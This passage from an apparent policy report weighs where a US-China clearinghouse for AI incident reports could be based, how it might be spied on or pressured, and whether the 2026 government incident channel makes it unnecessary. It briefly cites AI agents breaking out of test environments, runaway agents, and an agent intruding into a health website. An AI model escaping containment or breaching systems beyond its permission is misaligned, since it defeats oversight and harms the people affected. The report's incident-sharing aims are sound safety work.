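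Smaller groups have chosen Singapore too. AI Governance Exchange, a project to connect Chinese and Western specialists, planned to use it as neutral ground. The consultancy Concordia AI has offices in Beijing and Singapore, according to Luma's *AI Governance in Singapore*, and its chief executive, Brian Tse, also sat on the steering committee.

American and Chinese AI companies already operate in Singapore. Ang (2026), in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*, reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have opened applied AI labs there, that Anthropic has been hiring and that Tencent has expanded. One technology executive told her that researchers at some of his Chinese customers can't leave China without telling the government, so those companies need local staff in Singapore. A Chinese lab's Singapore staff could therefore attend clearinghouse meetings more easily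 than its engineers in Beijing or Hangzhou, but those engineers are the ones who would know why a training run failed.

Singapore's technical staff have experience running AI tests with other countries. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and its South Korean counterpart tested whether AI agents could finish routine office tasks without leaking data, according to the Singapore institute's web page on the 2026 consensus. The Singapore institute also brought in testers from 14 countries to look for data leaks in AI applications. *Strengthening global AI safety* notes that an earlier round of this testing included experts from China. None of this work required a lab to show foreigners an unreleased model. Teo said in May that Singapore would start accrediting private AI testers, whom a clearinghouse could hire to examine a lab's logs.

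Singapore's main weakness is its dependence on both countries. Beijing's order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved to Singapore, shows that Chinese law can still apply to a company after it relocates. American rules apply in Singapore too. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to keep China from remotely using advanced American chips in data centers in Singapore and four other countries, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). A clearinghouse that let Chinese reviewers reproduce a failure on such chips might need an American license.

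### Switzerland

Switzerland has long carried messages between governments that don't speak to each other. In 1980 it became the protecting power for the United States in Iran, a formal role in which a country looks after one state's interests in another and carries messages between them. After an American strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, the two governments exchanged messages through the Swiss embassy in Tehran while threatening each other in public.

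A protecting power delivers a message unchanged and says who sent it. It doesn't need to judge whether the message is true or remove clues to its source, so Swiss diplomats have little practice in the hardest part of a clearinghouse's work. Washington and Beijing also don't need a protecting power to pass messages between them, because they have embassies in each other's capitals. They might still value Swiss discretion, and their officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

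In 2022 Russia refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine in Moscow, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral because it had joined Western sanctions. Singapore imposed its own sanctions on Russia that year. In a crisis over Taiwan, China might reject either country as host for the same reason.

#### Who can get immunity

Swiss Federal Assembly's *Host State Act* (2007) sets out who may receive immunity in Switzerland. The protections can include inviolable premises, archives and correspondence, and immunity from lawsuits. A body must be nonprofit, work in international relations and be of special interest to Switzerland. It must also fit one of the Act's categories, and four are relevant here:

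| Category | Main condition | Difficulty for a clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|
| Body created by treaty | The treaty gives it specific tasks | Governments would have to negotiate a treaty |
| Quasi-governmental organization | Most members are states or other public bodies | With 12 private labs as members, at least 13 public members would have to join |
| Other international body | It works closely with states or international organizations on their usual tasks, plays a key role and is widely recognized | A new clearinghouse would not be widely recognized yet |
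| International nongovernmental organization | It is an association or foundation under Swiss law | The Act gives it no immunity |

A clearinghouse that a dozen companies founded on their own would start in the last row. It could receive Swiss subsidies, but a Swiss judge could order it to open its files. The third row is the most promising, though the Act allows it only "by way of exception".

The Act is useful for a pilot because it allows the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, to let the foreign ministry grant immunity for a limited period. A grant that is indefinite or lasts a year or more requires consultation with the local canton and its neighbors. The Federal Council can also revoke immunity if a body abuses it, so a clearinghouse should ask for outside arbitration of any accusation of abuse.

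#### Two articles of the criminal code

Swiss criminal law offers some protection even without immunity. Article 271 of the criminal code forbids anyone to perform official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission. An American investigator or a Chinese police officer who came to Geneva to question the staff for a court case could go to prison. But a foreign prosecutor could still ask the Swiss authorities for help through official channels. If they agreed, Swiss police could seize the files of a clearinghouse without immunity.

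Article 273 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it a crime to pass a business secret to a foreign government, organization or company. It would deter an employee from selling a lab's report, but it could also cover the clearinghouse's ordinary work of sending one company's information to foreign ones. Consent from the secret's owner usually solves this, so each lab should consent in writing when it approves the final text. A lab can't consent on behalf of its suppliers, so the screeners would have to cut any supplier's secrets from the report. It is uncertain how far the article protects a secret with no real connection to Switzerland, such as one that a Californian lab has merely stored in Geneva.

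#### Swiss AI diplomacy

Switzerland will host the next global AI summit in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and governments, companies and researchers can contribute through events in the preceding months, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The government's delegate for the summit, Fabiola Gianotti, ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, so she knows how to manage scientists from many countries. The clearinghouse's founders could present it at the summit, since Switzerland will want the event to produce something concrete. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*, so Swiss interest may fade afterwards.

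Switzerland also has strong technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all employ researchers in Zurich. The Chinese labs seem to have a much smaller presence there than in Singapore. Unlike Singapore, Switzerland was not a founding member of the international network of government AI safety institutes, so a clearinghouse in Geneva would have to recruit more of its own testers.

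### International organizations

An existing organization could save the founders the trouble of negotiating a headquarters agreement, but few have both countries as members:

| Organization | United States | China | Role in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Experts serve as individuals | Experts serve as individuals | Summarizes research |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Entitled to take part | Entitled to take part | Discussion among governments |
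| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Member | Member | Technical standards and an annual AI summit |
| OECD | Member | Not a member | Incident monitor and reporting form |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Member | Not a member | Joint testing and methods |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not a member | Founding member | Help with AI for developing countries |

The UN's panel and Global Dialogue are poorly suited to receiving confidential reports. The panel's 40 experts publish assessments of research and have no staff to investigate incidents. The United States also voted against their appointment in February 2026. The first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July, was open to all 193 member states. According to GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*, Secretary-General António Guterres used it to appeal for worldwide controls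 on AI.

Trump rejected that idea four months later at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China. Business Standard quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", his term for superintelligence. A Turkish report, Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), describes him as opposing "globalist" regulation. The difference matters to a clearinghouse because a voluntary exchange of lessons is hardly "robust" regulation, but an American official could easily call it "globalist" if the UN ran it.

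Trump did not reject all cooperation. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account of his meeting with Xi Jinping that day, Trump called for working together on superintelligence, and Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the account describes no specific safety mechanism. A small technical body with a modest name would probably have a better chance in Washington than an agency that 193 governments oversee.

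The ITU is the strongest UN candidate. It has dealt with communications between rival states since 1865, already has immunity in Geneva, and lets companies join alongside governments. A Chinese official led it until the end of 2022, and an American succeeded him. It was not on Trump's list of organizations to leave, although his review was continuing, according to the memorandum. But its expertise is in telecommunications, and its member states would expect a say in a program this sensitive. Many of them use American and Chinese models, so they would want to read the reports.

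The OECD and the network of safety institutes have more relevant experience, the OECD in incident reporting and the institutes in model testing. But neither was designed to include China, and a Chinese lab would be reporting its failures to a group made up mostly of American allies. The institutes are also government bodies, so labs might fear that a confidential report would reach a regulator.

The World AI Cooperation Organization has the opposite problem. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the founders signed its agreement on July 16 and put its headquarters in Shanghai. The founders included Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, and eight more countries soon joined, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), which adds that the leadership was still undecided.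 No major Western democracy is a member. An American lab could hardly justify storing its incident reports in Shanghai, where Chinese security law applies.

According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), proposals built around losing control of AI are likely to make little progress in Beijing, and joint work against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI has better prospects. Xi's words in Shenzhen suggest that Beijing has not entirely ruled out discussing loss of control. Still, a clearinghouse might do better to present a runaway agent as an engineering fault than as a step toward catastrophe.

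### Mixed forms

A clearinghouse set up as a private foundation could seek its own headquarters agreement, as Gavi, an alliance that supplies vaccines to poor countries, did. Gavi is a Swiss foundation whose board includes governments, vaccine makers and charities. It began work in 2000, and in 2009 Switzerland gave it immunity as an "other international body". By then Gavi had billions of dollars in government backing and years of results, so a new foundation should expect to operate without immunity at first.

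The foundation could limit the danger by holding very little information. If it used the group signatures described earlier, its staff would have no senders' names to give a court. It could also begin with general lessons that it planned to publish anyway.

Having offices in both Singapore and Geneva would help once the clearinghouse began receiving more sensitive reports. The Singapore office could check and edit the text, while the Geneva office kept the record linking each case number to the lab that sent the report. A court or a thief would then need to reach both offices to connect a lab to its report. The offices would have to be separate legal entities, since a Singapore court could otherwise order the organization to fetch its records from Geneva. The cities are seven hours apart in winter, so their combined office hours would cover 15 hours of each day, which is useful for urgent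 warnings.

Under this arrangement, the founders would have to negotiate with two hosts, and a quarrel with either could stop the work. Geneva staff would need Singapore's help to get even a simple question to the sender, and each transfer creates another chance for a leak. At a dozen reports a month, the extra protection may not be worth the trouble until the clearinghouse starts handling capability warnings or incidents that could lead to lawsuits.

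Washington and Beijing could support either form without joining it. Each could send the host a letter saying that it permits its labs to take part and won't try to obtain the clearinghouse's files. Such letters would be easier to get than a treaty, but also easier to withdraw. They would strengthen an application for Swiss immunity.

### How the candidates compare

| Candidate | Acceptance by both capitals | Immunity | Technical skill | Speed | Staying power |
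|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Good | Fair | Good | Good | Fair |
| Switzerland | Good | Fair, with a written route to good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| ITU | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor | Good |
| Other UN AI bodies | Poor | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| OECD | Poor | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Poor | Poor | Good | Fair | Poor |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Poor | Untested | Untested | Untested | Poor |
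| Private foundation with twin offices | Good | Fair | Good | Fair | Good |

The American and Chinese governments seem less likely to refuse a clearinghouse in Singapore or Switzerland than one elsewhere, because American and Chinese officials or scientists have already met in both places to discuss AI. Neither government has publicly agreed to a clearinghouse in either place. The United States and China are both members of the ITU, but its UN affiliation alone could lead Washington to refuse.

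The immunity ratings assume that the members are companies. Singapore has protected a center that governments created by treaty, but a private clearinghouse would have to negotiate similar protection. Switzerland has written down the conditions for an exception, so lawyers could at least design a clearinghouse to meet them. The UN bodies and the OECD already have immunity. The network of institutes is a loose partnership with no files or premises of its own to protect.

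Singapore has more relevant expertise because its institute already tests AI agents. It would probably also be faster, since it has a small central government and no cantons to consult, though the piracy center took two years to open after its treaty. A UN body would need the consent of far more governments, and the long argument at the World Health Organization over sharing pathogens suggests how slow that can be.

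Staying power is the hardest criterion to judge. The ITU has kept rivals together through two world wars, but mostly on matters such as radio frequencies, where leaving would have hurt the country that left. The OECD and the World AI Cooperation Organization rate poorly because each would start without one of the two sides. A foundation with offices in Singapore and Geneva rates best among the new bodies because it could move its work to one office if the other's host country became unacceptable to either side. It would still close if either government ordered its labs to stop reporting.

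## How could the clearinghouse be spied on, captured or pressured?

Intelligence services could hack the clearinghouse or recruit its staff, a government could gain influence through its budget or its director, and Washington or Beijing could threaten the country that hosts it. All of this has happened to comparable organizations or to the likely hosts. Good technical defences would limit what a thief could steal, but they would do much less against political pressure, because a host or a director can give in to it without any data being stolen.

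### What a spy would find

The clearinghouse would hold far less information about any lab's models than the lab's own servers do, but it would collect the failures of about a dozen labs in one place and explain them in plain language. A spy who found an unfixed weakness in a model could attack the companies that use that model. The spy could also use the files to guess which labs were ahead, since a lab whose agents break out of well-built test environments probably has stronger agents than one whose agents never do.

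Members' questions would help a spy too, because each one shows what a lab has not worked out. Deposits in escrow would be the most valuable, since they could describe capabilities that a lab had told no one else about. Each government would also want to know what its own labs had admitted to foreigners, so a lab's own government might break into the clearinghouse.

A spy who couldn't read the files might still learn something from the traffic. A large encrypted upload from DeepSeek at three in the morning would suggest something had just gone wrong there. Labs could hide this by sending a file of the same size every day, filled with random data when they had nothing to report.

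### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a company in the Swiss town of Zug, sold cipher machines to more than 100 countries, helped by Switzerland's reputation for neutrality. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company and had its machines weakened so that they could read customers' messages. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, but the CIA remained an owner until the company's liquidation in 2018. Journalists exposed the operation in February 2020. Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair* summarizes the Swiss parliamentary inquiry that followed.

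The inquiry's report, *Affaire Crypto AG* (Délégation des Commissions de gestion, 2020), found that Swiss intelligence had known since autumn 1993 that foreign intelligence services owned the company. The Swiss service used this knowledge to decode messages and later cooperated with the Americans. Swiss police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but had to close the case without establishing who owned it, while the intelligence service kept what it knew from the politicians in charge. The ministers in office when the story broke had learned of the foreign ownership only in autumn 2019.

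The cooperation was also legal. Swiss law in 2020 allowed a foreign intelligence service to use a Swiss company to gather information about other countries, provided the service worked with Swiss intelligence. The Délégation des Commissions de gestion wanted ministers to weigh the political consequences before any such operation.

A Chinese lab considering whether to send reports of its failures to Geneva would know this history. China and the Soviet Union never bought Crypto AG's machines, apparently because they suspected the company's Western ties. A promise from the Swiss government not to spy on the clearinghouse would help a little, but nobody could check it. Open encryption software would help more because engineers from both countries could inspect it, while Crypto AG's customers largely had to trust the company's designs.

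### Break-ins

In April 2018, four Russian military intelligence officers traveled to The Hague to break into the network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which was then examining the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer. The men parked a rented car at the hotel next door with an antenna hidden in the back and equipment for capturing Wi-Fi traffic and login codes, according to Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'*. Dutch intelligence, which had been watching the men, stopped the operation and expelled them.

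American prosecutors later charged the four, along with three colleagues. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* says they had planned to go on to a Swiss laboratory in Spiez that worked for the OPCW. In Lausanne in September 2016, two of them had already used a hotel's Wi-Fi to get into the laptop of a Canadian anti-doping official, and other hackers then used the stolen login details to enter the agency's network in Canada. No court has tested these charges, and Russia denies them, but they suggest that the clearinghouse's staff should never travel with reports.

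According to the charges, hackers also published private or medical information about some 250 athletes, after altering some of the documents. A thief could similarly leak a doctored report that made a rival lab look reckless, and a clearinghouse that had deleted the original couldn't disprove it. Before deleting each report, the clearinghouse could save a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word and that in practice nobody can turn back into the text. It could then show that a doctored report didn't match any fingerprint on file.

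The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) suffered a more damaging attack. Immunity can keep police out of an office in Geneva, but it doesn't prevent hacking. Hackers entered the ICRC's servers through an unpatched flaw on November 9, 2021, and the ICRC confirmed the breach 70 days later, on January 18, 2022. The hackers had access to data on more than 515,000 people, including detainees and families separated by war. The ICRC's *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022) reports that the data came from at least 60 national societies.

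The data were encrypted, but the hackers could read them by disguising themselves as legitimate users (ICRC, 2022). They had written code to run only on the targeted servers, so they clearly wanted these files in particular. The ICRC presumes that they copied the data. It received no ransom demand and could not establish who was responsible. As of June 2022, it knew of no publication or sale of the data. This fits spying better than theft for profit, but it isn't proof.

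Singapore has had intruders too. In July 2025 it disclosed that a group known as UNC3886 was attacking its critical infrastructure, and in February 2026 it added that the group had targeted all four major telecoms operators. In one case the group got past a firewall through a previously unknown flaw, and it stole a small amount of technical data. More than 100 defenders worked on the response for over eleven months. They found no evidence that the group had taken customer records or disrupted services, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Largest Multi-Agency Cyber Operation Mounted to Counter Threat* (2026).

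The agency's statement did not name a country, but The Record describes the group as linked to China. A small state has good reasons not to accuse a large one in public. The clearinghouse's members would still need to know about any break-in, so the contract should require the clearinghouse to tell them within a few days, whatever the host prefers to say.

Ordinary criminals are also a growing problem. Average monthly reports of cyber incidents in Singapore have tripled since September 2026 compared with January to August, according to AsiaOne's *Average monthly reported cyber incidents have tripled since September compared to Jan–Aug* (2026). The authorities believe the attacks are opportunistic rather than part of a campaign against the country.

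### Capture from within

A government that controlled the clearinghouse could benefit without stealing anything. It could hold back embarrassing reports or rush out warnings that slowed its rivals.

Money can create this influence without an explicit bargain. In 2017 the World Bank was asking its member governments for more capital, and it wanted China's support. A draft of its annual ranking of business conditions showed China falling from 78th place to 85th. Staff changed some of the data, and the published ranking kept China at 78th. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the Bank, reported in 2021 that the president's office and the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, had pressed staff to make the changes. The Bank scrapped the ranking, and Georgieva, who denied wrongdoing, kept her later job as head of the International Monetary Fund.

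A clearinghouse director negotiating next year's budget with a large lab could feel the same temptation when that lab's report arrived. Setting fees several years ahead would help, as would keeping anyone who raises money out of decisions about reports.

Governments can also pressure a clearinghouse through the choice of its director. In 2002 the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget, forced out the organization's first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani. Member states had unanimously given him a second term in 2000. American officials accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said he was targeted for trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which could have sent inspectors there while Washington was considering war. In April 2002 the members voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstaining, to dismiss him. An international labor tribunal ruled the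 dismissal unlawful the next year and awarded him damages, but he did not return to the post.

The ruling came too late to protect the organization's independence. A clearinghouse could give its director a single long term and have outside arbitrators decide whether misconduct had occurred before any dismissal. Appointments could require support from both the American and the Chinese labs. That would keep out an obvious partisan, though the two sides might leave the post empty or settle on someone too weak to challenge either of them.

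The oldest way to spy on or influence an international body is through its staff. In 1985 a US Senate committee estimated that about a quarter of the Soviet citizens working in the UN Secretariat were intelligence officers. Moscow chose the Soviet staff, sent them for fixed terms and took part of their salaries. The estimate came from a rival government, which had also recruited spies there. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet under-secretary-general of the UN, secretly worked for the CIA before he defected in 1978. The clearinghouse should therefore hire its own staff and refuse employees on loan from a government or a lab, since people on loan will eventually need their old employer's approval.

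### Pressure on Singapore

Beijing has shown how it can control a company in Singapore. Manus, which makes AI agents, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced it was buying the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion. China opened a review of the deal in January 2026. In March it summoned the two Singapore-based founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and did not let them leave China, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Star's *Beijing blocks US$2bil sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta* (2026).

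On April 27, China's planning agency banned Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus in a one-line statement that gave no reasons (Chan, Leung and Chan, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). In August, Manus said it would become independent again and, as part of separating from Meta and complying with regulators, would delete data that some users had generated since the sale (China Daily, *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*, 2026).

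Beijing did all this without searching an office in Singapore or persuading a Singaporean court, because the founders came when it summoned them. A lawyer quoted by Ang said that regulators had "looked straight through the Singapore holding structure to the technology's Chinese origin." A clearinghouse would have no Chinese founders selling a company to Americans, so it would be a less tempting target. But its Chinese analysts would want to visit their families in China, where officials could question the analysts about what they had read.

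Washington also has leverage over Singapore. Ang notes that Singapore faced the prospect of losing the best American AI when Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models in June. Berger (2026), writing about investment before Beijing banned the Manus sale, described Singapore as "bending to both sides' contradictory demands as long as deals keep flowing." A clearinghouse would bring in little money, so Singapore might defend it less firmly than it defends its banks, though the prestige of hosting it would give Singapore some reason to protect it.

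### Pressure on Switzerland

Switzerland exports a great deal to both rivals. The dispute with Washington since 2025 shows how exposed that makes it:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 31, 2025 | The United States imposed an additional tariff of 39% on Swiss goods |
| November 14, 2025 | A non-binding agreement limited the tariff to 15% |
| June 29, 2026 | Switzerland published further concessions on matters such as recognizing American product standards |
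| July 24, 2026 | A new American tariff of 12.5% hit Switzerland and around 60 other countries, over forced labor |
| November 2026 | The US trade representative proposed duties of up to 15% |

The first row comes from economiesuisse's *Lower tariffs, more foresight* (2025), the second from the Swiss government's *Declaration of intent between the USA and Switzerland on US additional tariffs* (2025), and the third from the Swiss government's *US tariffs* (2026). The last two rows are based on Swissinfo's *US imposes new tariff of 12.5% on Switzerland over forced labour* (2026) and Le News' *America to raise tariffs on Swiss imports to 15%* (2026).

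The dispute was about trade, and none of these accounts describes an American demand about a body in Geneva. But the November 2025 deal also expanded cooperation on export controls and sanctions, according to the White House's *The United States, Switzerland, and Liechtenstein Reach a Historic Trade Deal* (2025). If Washington later objected to one of the clearinghouse's Chinese members, it could raise the matter in those talks while Swiss exporters worried about further tariffs. Beijing could also offer or delay trade benefits. In August 2026 it agreed to phase out tariffs on 99.8% of Swiss exports, according to Swissinfo's *Deal reached to abolish nearly all tariffs on Swiss exports to China* (2026).

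Switzerland can also take a side quickly. After Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, the Swiss government at first said only that it would prevent people from using Switzerland to evade other countries' sanctions. On February 28, under heavy pressure at home and abroad, it adopted the European Union's sanctions. It argued that neutrality concerns military matters and allows a country to impose economic measures. Russia disagreed, and for that reason refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine. In September 2026, Swissinfo reported, Swiss voters heavily rejected a stricter definition of neutrality that would have limited such sanctions.

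In a crisis over Taiwan, Swiss neutrality might not protect a Chinese lab's membership. If the EU sanctioned the lab and Switzerland followed, the clearinghouse might need official permission even to send it a warning. Switzerland could also have less time to look for a compromise than it would in tariff talks, which give a host country months.

### Testing the defences

| Defence | What it would stop | What would remain |
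|---|---|---|
| Keep little and delete early | Theft of old files | An intruder who watches new reports arrive |
| Split keys between two custodians | Theft or pressure at one custodian | Copying by someone allowed to open the file |
| Balance the staff | Quiet favoritism toward one country | A spy from either country |
| Allow outside audits | Careless security and biased decisions | Anything insiders hide from the auditors |
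| Publish funding | Unnoticed dependence on one payer | Secret owners, and open threats to stop paying |

Early deletion has the clearest benefit. Suppose the clearinghouse receives 12 reports a month and deletes senders' names after 60 days. It would then hold about 24 names at any time. An intruder who stayed for 70 days, as in the Red Cross breach, would see those names and the 28 that arrived during the intrusion, or 52 in all. If the clearinghouse had kept every name for three years, the same intruder would see about 460.

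Deleting records can make sources less safe. Swiss intelligence had destroyed some of its files, and the Délégation des Commissions de gestion found in its Crypto AG inquiry that this was not a proven way to protect sources. It could even endanger former sources, because officials might later act without knowing that those sources existed. Similarly, a clearinghouse that had deleted its record of who sent a report couldn't warn that lab after a leak. The lab should keep a receipt with the case number, like the strip that NASA returns to pilots, so that it can recognize its own report.

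Suppose the key to be split between two custodians is the number 7. A computer draws a random line that starts at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 4*x*, and gives one custodian the point where *x* is 1 and *y* is 11, and the other the point where *x* is 2 and *y* is 15. The two points together determine the line, and so the key, but a single point could lie on a line that starts anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing about the key.

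If each custodian had a 10% chance of being robbed each year, and the risks were independent, a thief would get both shares only 1% of the time. But if each also had a 5% chance of losing its share or refusing to use it, the clearinghouse would be locked out of its files nearly 10% of the time. Adding a third custodian and letting any two open a file would cut the risk of a lockout to 0.7% but raise the risk of theft to 2.8%. That seems like a good trade, provided the custodians don't all run the same software, since one flaw could then expose them all.

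Split keys protect a file only while it is closed. The Red Cross hackers read encrypted data by posing as people with permission. The clearinghouse's analysts will have to open reports to edit them, and they should do so on computers with no internet connection. Anthropic and OpenAI, both likely members, announced cryptographic discoveries in December, so they may know how to attack systems that protect the other members' reports. Before choosing an encryption system, the founders should ask both companies which ones are unaffected.

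Balancing the staff between Americans and Chinese helps prevent bias but makes spying easier, because people from both countries work inside the clearinghouse. One compromise would be to let only staff from other countries handle raw reports, and have American and Chinese reviewers judge the evidence after identifying details are removed. Intelligence agencies can recruit staff from other countries too, so two people should have to be present whenever anyone opens a raw report.

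Outside auditors can miss what they aren't told about. The parliamentary body that oversees Swiss intelligence examined cryptology in 2007 and 2009, and the defence ministry did not mention Crypto AG either time. Technical tests depend less on honest answers. A specialist company working for the Red Cross found the anomaly that exposed the breach, and outside testers tried to break into the repaired systems before they went back online. The clearinghouse could also plant invented reports in its files and never send them to members. If details from those reports appeared in a government briefing or a competitor's product, it would know someone had been reading the files.

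Published accounts would not have exposed Crypto AG's owners, who hid behind a law firm in Liechtenstein, so the clearinghouse would have to name the people and institutions ultimately behind each payment. Even that might not prevent pressure, since everyone at the World Bank knew how much China's support mattered and the ranking still changed. The budget cap and cash reserve suggested earlier would do more than disclosure, because the director could then afford to lose a payer.

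None of the five defences would stop a foreign government from threatening the host country with tariffs. The best protection is to limit what the host could concede. If the host holds no keys, has no say over the director and cannot order the release of a report, the foreign government can at most demand that it close the office.

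## Does the government channel agreed in 2026 make an intermediary unnecessary?

The channel does not make an intermediary unnecessary, at least in the form the two governments have described so far. It is for serious incidents, so it would leave out near misses, most research findings and anything a lab would rather not tell its own government. It would handle an emergency better than a clearinghouse, though, because officials warned about a runaway agent need to know whose agent it is.

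### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. Xiao (2026) calls this gap remarkable for the world's two leading AI powers in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Zhu's *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (2026). Karson and Koh note that Bessent said at the time that the two countries would probably begin discussions within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

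The talks took about four months to begin. Beforehand, Triolo predicted that the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what defines a frontier model, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. After the weekend of September 19 and 20, Bessent instead proposed that each country warn the other about dangerous AI incidents, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026).

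Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government announced the channel in a single sentence. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on Friday, September 25, and China's State Council followed on Saturday. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House promised "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the Chinese text is almost identical but uses "AI" instead of "SI". The White House had said that both sides would use "SI", Trump's term. This difference is harmless, but the people using the channel in an emergency will need to agree on more difficult terms.

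Bessent gave the fullest description on November 10. According to Newsroom America's summary, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he said the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, keep human judgment in command of the technology, and set up a direct channel so that either nation could promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models".

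Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention the incident channel. The next day Bessent praised a different result, an understanding that humans should always take part in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

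The two governments' new Board of Trade, by contrast, held its first meeting by video on November 13 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the AI channel was open. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What the governments haven't settled in public

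The channel's biggest gap is that it has no clear threshold for use. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. If an American lab's agent broke into a Chinese health website and did little damage, as OpenAI's did in Australia, Washington could reasonably decide to use the channel or not to.

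Nobody has said who will answer the line, either. Bessent led the American side of the talks, but the Treasury doesn't test AI models. A similar mismatch hurt the 2024 talks in Geneva, where the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that Beijing seemed to see those talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington saw them as specialized risk management. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of U.S. administration, mainly because of its staffing, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

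If Beijing still sees AI talks as a sign of good relations, it may suspend them during disputes to show displeasure, which would make the channel unreliable in an emergency.

The governments also haven't said what obligations the recipient of a warning has to the sender. If the Chinese government reported that a Chinese lab had lost control of an agent, American officials would want to alert American companies, and the lab's name would probably be in the newspapers within a day. Officials will hesitate to send a warning unless the two sides agree beforehand on who may see it.

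### The case for a direct line

Karson and Koh wrote before the September agreement, but they give the most detailed argument for a similar channel. Theirs would connect only the two governments. It would be voluntary, limited to technical facts about incidents, and run by civilian agencies. They suggest the State Department for the American side, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with frontier labs. The foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, China's lead AI regulator, could run the Chinese side.

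The line would not be used for accusations. If one government clearly attacked the other with AI, the two would deal with that elsewhere. This leaves accidents, thefts by third parties and criminal misuse, where both governments would want the same outcome.

Suppose an American lab's agent gets into the network of a Chinese power company. To the company, this looks like an American attack. The lab tells Washington, and within an hour an American official tells a Chinese official that the agent is malfunctioning and explains which machines it is using and how to cut it off. The Chinese official can check part of this immediately by trying the instructions. A clearinghouse would remove the lab's name, but the message is useful mostly because it names the lab and a government vouches for it.

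The record of earlier lines is poor:

| Year | Event | What happened on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline go unanswered |
| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan | Calls on the same hotline go unanswered |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House, visits Taiwan | China leaves the Defense Telephone Link dormant |
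| 2023 | A Chinese balloon crosses the United States | China leaves the link dormant again |

The table is based on Karson and Koh, who add that the Defense Telephone Link, which connects the two militaries, requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. The cyber hotline that opened in 2016 was civilian, and outsiders don't know whether it ever helped.

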